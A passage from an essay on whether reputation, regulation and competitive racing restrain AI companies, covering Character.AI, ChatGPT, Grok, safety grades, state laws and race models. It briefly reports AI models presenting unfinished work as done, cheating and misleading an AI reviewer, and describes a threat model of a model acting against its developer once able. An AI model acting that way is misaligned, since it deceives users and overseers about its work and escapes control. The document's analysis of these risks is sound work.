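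In a hypothetical example, five companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, so the chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%. If market pressure leads four of them to cut their risk to 0.1% and the fifth stays at 1%, the total falls to 1.4%. Gleave's version is therefore too strong, since the four careful companies have removed most of the danger. But they can't do much more, because even if they became perfectly safe, the total would still be 1%. And if the fifth company cuts corners to keep up and its risk rises to 5%, the total becomes 5.4%, higher than the original 4.9%.

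The least careful company matters this much only if its models are capable enough to do serious damage. Martin counted xAI among the four leading American developers in September 2026, so Rinehart's exception is important.

Adler and Amodei may largely agree here. Amodei's argument has never depended on the race to the top being sufficient, and he now wants binding law as well. If they disagree, it is about how much the market can do before such law is in place.

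### Character.AI

Character.AI let people invent chatbot characters and talk to them for as long as they liked, and many of its users were teenagers. In 2023 investors valued the company at $1 billion. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had sexually and emotionally abused her son, who had killed himself at 14. More families then sued. The company settled a group of these cases in 2026 for an undisclosed sum, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported for the news site Futurism.

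In November 2025 Character.ai stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, which removed much of what had attracted them. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In December a buyer won the app, the models and some 21 million user accounts at auction for $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That sum and the $20 million Disney had agreed to pay to license the company's intellectual property together come to less than 5% of the 2023 valuation.

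Character.AI's bankruptcy is not clear evidence that the market punishes dangerous products, because the company was also very expensive to run. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company listed its high costs first, then "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that by the company's own account the business would have been unsustainable even without legal problems. The lawsuits hastened the bankruptcy, but they reflect legal liability more than reputation.

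There is little sign that users left. A buyer still thought 21 million accounts were worth having, though an account isn't the same as an active user. The founders went to Google in August 2024, before the first of these lawsuits. Google paid $2.7 billion to rehire them and license the company's technology, and much of the money went to existing shareholders. So the people who built and funded the product had largely been able to cash out before the scandal. As at Boeing, much of the penalty came too late to affect those who had made the early decisions.

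### ChatGPT

A company can quickly fix a fault that annoys its customers. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot flatter people absurdly. Users complained and posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, without a lawsuit.

But customers complain only about flattery they dislike. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). If the states are right, some of the worst harm came from a quality that many users liked, and someone with a delusion may well prefer a chatbot that agrees with him.

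In August 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stricter limits and parental controls. Florida had sued the company in June, and private plaintiffs have brought dozens of cases, so fear of courts and governments is at least as likely to have prompted the launch as fear of losing customers. OpenAI says it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack.

Nobody yet knows what the suits will cost. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, compares them with the $18 billion that Meta agreed to pay to settle claims over children's safety on its social networks. That would be a large bill, but it is less than 2% of the valuation of more than $1 trillion at which OpenAI was preparing to sell shares in September. Florida's suit was already public by then, so it had not scared investors away. Customers have not visibly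 left in large numbers either. OpenAI has lost well-known staff over safety, including Leike, but they were mostly worried about the race towards more powerful AI.

The states' complaints do touch on that race, because they also accuse OpenAI of giving life to "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). But the attorneys general are using consumer-protection law, which is better suited to companies deceiving their customers than to attacks on people who aren't customers.

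### Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, xAI's chatbot, would undress people in photographs. They used it to make sexualised images of women who had posted ordinary pictures of themselves, and some images of children. The customers who requested the images got what they wanted, and the harm fell on people who had not asked Grok for anything.

This is a problem for the argument that, because customers want models that follow instructions, competition rewards alignment. Grok followed instructions and the harm fell on other people, who would have been no safer with a more obedient model.

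Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general, the European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened investigations. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). X at first threatened to punish users who made illegal images. It then restricted image-making on the network to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

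The limit to paying subscribers came on 9 January, just before Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok and Ofcom opened its formal investigation, so it was not a response to them, though X may have expected them. The limit on editing pictures came afterwards. Neither change solved the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found sexualised deepfakes still on the platform. Stanciuc's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (2026) reports that in July the British MP Jess Asato asked the court to make xAI build in permanent safeguards. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October.

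Investors did not abandon xAI. On 6 January, while the scandal was in the news around the world, the company announced that it had raised $20 billion. Investors had probably agreed to most of this before the scandal broke, so the timing is weaker evidence of their indifference than it seems. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, puts xAI's value at $230 billion and its revenue at $3.8 billion. In February SpaceX, which Elon Musk also controls, bought the company, after which xAI no longer had to raise money on its own reputation. Two of its co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left the same month, but neither publicly blamed the images. Users could presumably have left too, but there is no sign that many did.

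### Safety grades and valuations

Three scandals can't show whether careful companies generally do better. That would require comparing many companies' safety with their commercial success. The nearest thing to a measure of safety is the Future of Life Institute's index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous abilities to protecting whistleblowers. A perfect score is about 4. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leaders' scores and cautions that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

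The institute also campaigns. Its president, Max Tegmark, said in a *Los Angeles Times* article that a lack of regulation had put AI companies in a race to the bottom. But the reviewers are independent, and the top of the ranking is close to what most observers would expect.

The table shows four companies' grades and a valuation for each. The earlier scores come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The table omits Google DeepMind and Meta because their owners earn most of their money from advertising, so their share prices are a poor measure of what customers think of their AI.

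| Company | Score, July 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.64 | C+ (2.66) | Over $1 trillion (September 2026) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | C (2.28) | Over $1 trillion (September 2026) |
| xAI | 1.23 | F | $230 billion (January 2026) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | €11.7 billion (September 2025) |

The two companies with the best safety grades are also the two most valuable, which is consistent with the market rewarding safety. But if grades had nothing to do with value, this would still happen by chance one time in six. The valuations are also from different dates, in a year when AI companies' values rose very fast. Even if the link is real, success may lead to good grades, because a rich company can afford more testing and safety staff, or both may come from having better researchers. And xAI was worth many times more than Mistral, even though they got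 the same grade.

Changes over time are a slightly better test, because a race to the top should help the companies that lag behind catch up. From July 2025 to July 2026, OpenAI's gap behind Anthropic shrank from 0.54 points to 0.38, and Google DeepMind's from 0.88 to 0.65. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Small movements in the scores mean little, because the reviewers choose their own weights. But these movements fit Adler's view quite well, since most of the leading companies moved slightly closer together and one moved further away.

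### Faults that customers can't see

Companies got their worst grades in the index for existential safety, which includes their plans for keeping control of far more capable AI. No company got better than a D+, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. If customers were paying for this kind of safety, at least one company would probably be good at it.

Customers can reward safety only if they notice it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes months of work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks. The models often skipped the hardest parts and then presented the job as finished. On very hard tasks they sometimes cheated without making this clear, and their write-ups could convince an AI reviewer that they had succeeded. This is one researcher's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he was deliberately pushing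 them to their limits. But it shows how competition could go wrong, because a model that only appears to finish its work sells as well as one that does until customers find out.

He expects commercial pressure to remove the faults that are easy to notice and measure, and gives a 70% chance that the problems he met will shrink greatly within a year. He is more sceptical about tasks on which even human experts disagree about what a good answer is. He thinks commercial incentives might help there too but won't solve the problem. Research on how to control very capable AI consists largely of such tasks.

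Leike is more hopeful, but he grants that alignment is still in "easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Once people can't do that, training a model to score well in an audit would mean trusting a test that nobody can check. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also argues that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

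Visible faults and hidden dangers differ most when the risk is loss of control. The most dangerous model would serve its customers well for months and act against its developer only once it had the access and ability to succeed. Its customers would be satisfied until then, so their satisfaction is not evidence that the model is safe. Nearly all the market evidence concerns faults that outsiders could see, such as flattery, abuse of teenagers or indecent pictures. On a Lawfare podcast, Adler described much of the work on such faults as "brand safety", by which companies avoid giving offence, and distinguished it from the problem of AI systems that pursue goals nobody wants.

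Market pressure can still reduce some hidden dangers indirectly. Recruits may know about them, as Amodei's argument assumes. Gleave proposes inventing safety methods that also improve the product, so that even careless companies want them. Software that stops an agent from deleting a client's files might also catch one that is trying to escape. But some precautions only slow a company down and protect strangers, and those precautions have no obvious buyer.

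The Hugging Face incident is the closest thing so far to a test of how the market reacts to a loss of control, and it did not stop OpenAI from preparing its trillion-dollar share sale. OpenAI might have been worth more without the incident, but investors were evidently still willing to buy.

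## Whether governments respond, and whether companies fear that they will

If investors and customers don't penalize AI companies for harming strangers, governments will probably have to. A government can fine a company or ban its product. The prospect of a new law can also change what a company does, if the company believes that better behaviour would prevent it.

### How a law that nobody has passed can restrain a company

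Three economists, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), worked out this idea in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. They wanted to explain why companies sometimes cut pollution further than the law requires. In their model, events happen in this order:

1. Companies decide how much to clean up voluntarily.
2. The people who suffer from the pollution see the result and decide whether to campaign for regulation. A campaign is costly, because they have to find one another, learn the facts and pay organisers.
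3. If they campaign, both sides lobby, and the legislature sets a binding standard that depends on how hard each side pushes. If they don't, the voluntary clean-up is all they get.

The companies can predict how the public will react, so they clean up just enough to make a campaign not worth its cost.

Suppose a law would make AI companies test every new model for ten weeks, each week of testing is worth $100 million to the public, and campaigners would have to spend $300 million to get the law passed. If the companies do no testing, a campaign would gain the public $1 billion, far more than it costs. If they volunteer seven weeks, a campaign would add only three more, worth the same $300 million it costs, so nobody has a reason to start one and the companies avoid those three weeks of testing.

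Companies therefore volunteer less than the law would have required, and the gap grows with the cost of organising a public campaign. If a campaign cost only $100 million, the companies would have to volunteer nine weeks, but at $1 billion they would not have to volunteer any.

Maxwell and colleagues found that this can leave both sides better off under some conditions, because the public gets much of the benefit without paying for a campaign and the companies avoid a fight. But this conclusion fits pollution better than AI. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will usually keep using it after the campaign ends. A promise to test or to pause is easier to drop, and four of the leading AI companies had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause by July 2026. The public could threaten a new campaign each time, but only if it noticed that a company had backed away from its promise.

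Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on emissions of toxic chemicals in different US states. Federal law made factories report these emissions, many of which were legal. The researchers used membership of conservation groups to measure how easily a state's residents could organise, and found that a larger membership led companies to cut their emissions more, as the model predicts. However, people who join conservation groups may also avoid a polluter's products or refuse to work for it, so the result can't cleanly separate fear of new laws from fear for the company's reputation.

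When several companies face the same threat of government action, each would rather leave it to the others to reassure the public. If one company tests its models for longer and the public worries less, its rivals benefit without having done any testing themselves. However, there are few enough frontier AI companies to settle this by negotiating directly.

### Lobbying is often cheaper than safety

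Suppose the campaign in the example had an even chance of success instead of being certain to succeed. Each extra week of testing would then be worth an expected $50 million, so a $300 million campaign would pay only if the companies tested for over six weeks less than the law would require. They could therefore avoid a campaign by testing for four weeks. If lobbyists reduced the campaign's chance of success to 30%, the companies could avoid it without testing at all. A company can therefore lower the threat either by becoming safer or by making the law less likely, and if it cares only about money, it will do whichever costs less.

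The AI industry has spent a lot on politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants a single national framework in place of state laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who donated personally. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law who was running for Congress. Meta put $65 million into its own political committees.

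These sums are large for politics but tiny by the standards of the AI industry. OpenAI was seeking funding in September 2026 at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Leading the Future's $125 million is less than 0.01% of that. If postponing a model costs a company $100 million a week in sales, $125 million would cover about nine days of delay.

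It is harder to show that the spending works. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The law he signed a year later mostly requires disclosure. New York's legislature voted for fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that cut the maximum to $1 million. Both governors may have had reasons other than industry pressure. The industry also sometimes loses, as in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which several large technology companies had wanted.

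Companies can also lobby to increase the threat of government action. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. The model assumes that companies want the threat to go away, but a company that already takes precautions its rivals don't could gain from a law, since complying would cost the rivals more.

### What the US government did in 2026

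In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework", under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice.

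This is the best evidence that companies have something to fear. The government took a leading company's best products off the market for 19 days, without needing a new law or waiting for an accident. OpenAI was free to refuse a request, but a company will hesitate to refuse a government that has shown it can order a model withdrawn.

The evidence for deterrence would be stronger if companies knew what they had to avoid. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not make the framework's details public. A developer that has been through the process may learn privately what officials dislike, but its customers and the public learn nothing, so the result can't affect its reputation.

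Amodei wanted the government to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he called for mandatory testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI systems that automate AI research. He published the proposal in June, around the time his company was losing two of its models because of a government decision.

The government also penalised Anthropic for limiting how customers could use its models. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court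 upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one.

According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

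This dispute was about what customers may do with a model, not whether its developer can control it, so it doesn't show that the government punishes careful testing. But other developers could see that a company may lose government business by insisting on limits, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The public reacted differently, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend. In this case, reputation gave companies a reason to insist on limits while fear of government gave them a reason not to, although people who say that both restrain AI companies usually assume they work together.

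### State and European law

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but three large states have.

| Law | Takes effect | Companies with the main duties | What they must do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
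| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo an independent audit every year |

New York can impose a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's maximum fine per violation is also $1 million. Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

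These laws matter more for raising the chance that outsiders will learn of dangerous conduct than for their fines, which at $1 million or less are too small to deter a company worth $1 trillion. In the calculation at the start, a scandal would cost a company $15 billion. Raising the chance of discovery from 5% to 10% would add $750 million to its expected loss, 750 times the largest fine.

But the small fine also gives a company a reason to break the disclosure rule. If reporting an incident would cost billions in lost trust, a company that cared only about money would rather keep quiet and risk the $1 million fine. Whether it takes that risk will depend largely on its staff, whom California protects if they report dangers. Independent auditors should help too, although in most such schemes the company chooses and pays them, which was also the problem with Boeing's inspectors.

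The European Union has larger fines and has been slower to use them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in The National Law Review in July 2026, reported that the EU had that month postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay is only weak evidence of a retreat from regulating frontier companies, because those duties mostly concern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit. The Act's separate rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The law allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue for breaking them. A company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million, which is enough to matter if the company believes the European Commission would impose it.

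### The accord of 29 September

After the summer's hacking incidents, pressure for a federal response grew. On 29 September, the heads of the leading American AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name makes the document sound more ambitious than it is.

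Mark Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, signed too, as did Trump himself. Each company undertook to do four things:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure that they don't hack into systems.
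2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls are working and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. Bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to make the same check from outside.
4. Set up an independent committee of the board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

Much of this is sensible, and a company that did all of it well might have caught the faults behind the summer's incidents. But none of the four steps sets a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or keep it off the market. The outside auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a developer with weak controls that work as designed would pass.

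CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) also notes that companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. This fits fairly well with the model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which companies need to offer only what costs them little when a binding law is unlikely.

Nobody has the job of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcement. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would pursue bad actors. He left out the Federal Trade Commission, which normally acts when a company breaks its promises to consumers.

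Trump expected companies to keep their word because "if something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and he predicted that they would police each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The federal government was relying on this concern for reputation in place of a law. Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they can't see inside one another's computers. They may also keep quiet if a scandal at one company would bring regulation on all of them.

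On the same day, a bill that would have made reviews of frontier models mandatory failed in the Senate. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Warner expected Congress to stay away until after the elections on 3 November.

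Two weeks earlier John Kennedy, a Republican, had tried the same procedure with his AI Emergency Button Act, which the press called a "kill switch" bill. That failed too, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate never counted votes on either bill, and senators from both parties had introduced such bills, so these failures don't show that most senators opposed regulation.

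Some senators were negotiating a stronger bill together. Their draft would have given companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. A company could reasonably conclude from this that a federal law was unlikely soon, though possible eventually.

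### The case against self-policing

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, has long argued that when governments stand aside, technology companies write the rules to suit themselves. In *The Three Challenges of AI Regulation* (2023) he called for a specialised federal agency that could keep up with the technology. He wants companies to help draft codes, because they know the technology, and a public body to enforce them. The accord meets only the first half of this standard. Zuckerberg said that the companies' leaders had drafted the principles, but no agency can enforce them.

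Karpf's objection is more about competition. A company that slows down alone loses ground, however sincere its leaders are, and an accord without penalties does not change this. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center made a similar point to the press, saying that the American people bear the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions and that only liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

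There are reasonable answers to these critics. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, and Askell and colleagues made a similar point about regulators in 2019. A law written in 2023 would have focused on dangers that have since changed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the principles and solutions in an earlier report by the House's AI task force were already obsolete. Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation against the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety.

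Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start, and its text allows for Congress to make the four steps law later. The difficulty of keeping rules up to date is a better argument for a flexible agency than for no rules. It doesn't apply to simple duties, such as reporting a serious incident within three days, because these depend little on how the technology develops.

### The companies ask for a law

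At the end of November the companies asked again for binding rules. Amodei proposed that Congress base a law on five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and pacing of frontier AI development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block a model's training or release.

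Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen point out that similar appeals in September had led to nothing binding.

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture draws on an established idea in economics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry often acquires regulation for its own benefit, because rules can keep competitors out. The economist Bruce Yandle later illustrated how such rules win support with laws that stopped shops from selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists backed on moral grounds and bootleggers profited from. The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's example to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023),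 casting the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers.

Sacks's own argument is about fixed costs, and it is partly right. Suppose that audits and risk reports cost $20 million a year regardless of a company's size. That is 4% of revenue for a developer with $500 million a year, just big enough for the New York law to apply, but only 0.04% for one with $50 billion. This difference could help the larger company.

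But the revenue thresholds in the state laws exempt start-ups, and Congress could copy them. Sacks also worried about the many small custom models that businesses build for themselves, though a law limited to frontier models need not cover these either. VandeHei and Allen answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to regulate more widely, but doing so would strengthen Sacks's complaint about costs, because it is hard to widen a law's coverage while keeping the burden on small companies light.

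Whether a proposal amounts to capture depends on whom it would burden, so its details matter more than the motives behind it. A compulsory wait before companies can use a new model to help build the next one would mainly burden those with the best models and would affect few start-ups. This counts against Sacks's account but does not rule out Karpf's suspicion. If every company waits for the same time, the leader gives up some speed but stays in front, and its position becomes safer.

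The two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, published frameworks for federal law eight days apart in June 2026. Both dealt with preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, but they handled it differently. OpenAI's framework specified preemption far more fully than the methods for measuring danger, the thresholds or the institutions that would do the assessing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If Congress adopted the finished parts first, it would remove the state laws before anything had replaced them.

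Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asks for "surgical" preemption, so that states could keep regulating matters the federal law did not cover, such as child safety. The proposal would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators. A company trying to escape regulation would be very unlikely to propose these requirements, but one that already meets most of them might want its rivals to meet them too.

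A simpler reason to doubt all these requests is that leaders who expect Congress to do nothing can call for strict laws, win credit for responsibility and carry on as before. Their spending is a better guide to how serious they are. Anthropic paid for a campaign to support regulation, and it let outside evaluators into the company without waiting for a law. Brockman co-wrote OpenAI's November appeal for shared limits on AI's capabilities, but he was also one of the largest donors to the group fighting state AI laws. This isn't strictly a contradiction, since someone can want one strong national law instead of fifty different ones, but in 2026 there was no national law, only state ones.

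### Whether a threat deters when the government wants speed

On the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology and continued to oppose federal legislation. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. This evidence suggests that companies have little reason to worry about a new federal law.

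However, this administration had also withdrawn two of Anthropic's models in June. Companies know that it will act when something alarms it, despite its stated preference for speed. They also have to plan beyond one presidency, because a model trained in 2027 may still be in use under the next president. And a serious accident could change the present officials' minds within days. Even a company that thinks a law is unlikely this year has reason to avoid causing the accident that leads to one.

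For a threat to make companies safer, though, they must expect it to fall more heavily on careless companies than on careful ones. Let *a* be the chance that the government punishes a careless company, *b* the chance that it punishes a careful one anyway, and *C* the cost of the punishment. Care then saves the company

(*a* − *b*) × *C*

The threat of government action gives companies a reason to be careful only if careful companies are less likely to face it. Suppose that losing a model for some months costs a company $10 billion, and that the government would act against a careless company 30% of the time and a careful one 5% of the time. Being careful then saves an expected $2.5 billion. If the careful company's risk is instead 25%, being careful saves only $500 million, even though the careless company faces the same risk as before.

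Events in 2026 suggest that *b* is not small. The government punished Anthropic more severely than any other leading developer, even though Anthropic had the best safety grade. It may have deserved to lose its models in June, since the most capable models can be the most dangerous whoever builds them, and outsiders don't know what the officials saw. But the Pentagon punished it for something that most safety researchers would regard as a virtue. Because the testing framework is still secret, a rival looking at these two cases might decide that the way to avoid punishment is to stay on good terms with the White House.

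Officials who see AI as a contest with China also give companies more reason to press ahead, because a company that slows down may lose contracts and political favour. Basu describes Amodei, the most prominent advocate of pacing, as a bogeyman of the president's movement. But the White House evidently accepts that some dangers are worse than falling behind, since in the autumn it took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

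Basu also reports that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents began hacking other organisations. Any fear of government action was not enough to make them listen, though this was probably before the June withdrawal showed them what the government could do. American officials have less power over Chinese developers, and no order can recall a model once a company anywhere has released it for public download.

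## When competitors race and when they slow down

A company may fear a scandal, expect governments to react to one, and still cut its safety work because it expects its rivals to cut theirs. This is the main argument against relying on reputation and the prospect of government action, and it holds even if no company is reckless. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of reason for narrowing its promise to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if competitors kept going.

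### Why rivals cut safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the argument into a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose. If the AI fails, everyone gets nothing.

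How hard the teams race depends on what the losers get. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the better one leads by 0.2. If the loser gets nothing even when the race ends without disaster, the weaker team will give up almost all its safety to win. The leader can then stay ahead only by keeping its own safety level down to 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%. If the loser of a safe race gets half of what the winner gets, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The weaker team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, and it has no reason to do so, because a 20% chance of the winner's payoff is worth no more than a 40% chance of half that payoff. A larger lead also makes the race safer, while extra teams can make it more dangerous.

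Askell and colleagues described the race to the bottom as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each does better by not cooperating. Suppose two companies have each finished a model and can release it now or test it for a year. The table gives one company's expected profit over two years.

| | Rival tests for a year | Rival releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
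| Test for a year | $450 million | $180 million |
| Release now | $620 million | $400 million |

Each company earns $170 million more by releasing now if its rival tests, and $220 million more if the rival doesn't. So both release now and earn $400 million each, when they could have earned $450 million each if both had tested.

Askell and colleagues named five factors that make cooperation more likely. In terms of the table, they are:

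1. High trust: each company thinks the other will probably test.
2. Shared upside: if both test, each earns more than $450 million.
3. Low exposure: a company that tests while its rival releases earns more than $180 million.
4. Low advantage: a company that releases while its rival tests earns less than $620 million.
5. Shared downside: if both release, each earns less than $400 million.

Trust alone doesn't help here, because a company that is certain its rival will test still gains $170 million by releasing. The payoffs have to change first. Askell and colleagues think this has already happened in the drug industry, where speed is also valuable but regulation, liability and the market make unsafe products expensive. Repeated dealings also help, because a company that cheats today can expect its rivals to retaliate.

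In 2018 OpenAI tried to lower the stakes of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI and to help that rival instead, though OpenAI would decide which rivals qualified.

The figures in the table follow from a simple case of the model in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026). The whole market is worth $1 billion a year if the product is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, which would cost a company that released it $10 billion, and both companies' products share the same faults. Releasing now therefore loses $100 million on average in the first year. A year of testing would find any fault, but a company that releases first keeps 80% of the market when the other arrives, instead of half. The extra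 30% of the market is worth $270 million on average in the second year, which more than covers the loss.

Choi and colleagues found that companies are more likely to release models prematurely as the first company's advantage grows and as their models become more alike. Sometimes the timing depends only on what each company expects the other to do. Both would wait if each expected the other to wait, but both release early because each fears missing out.

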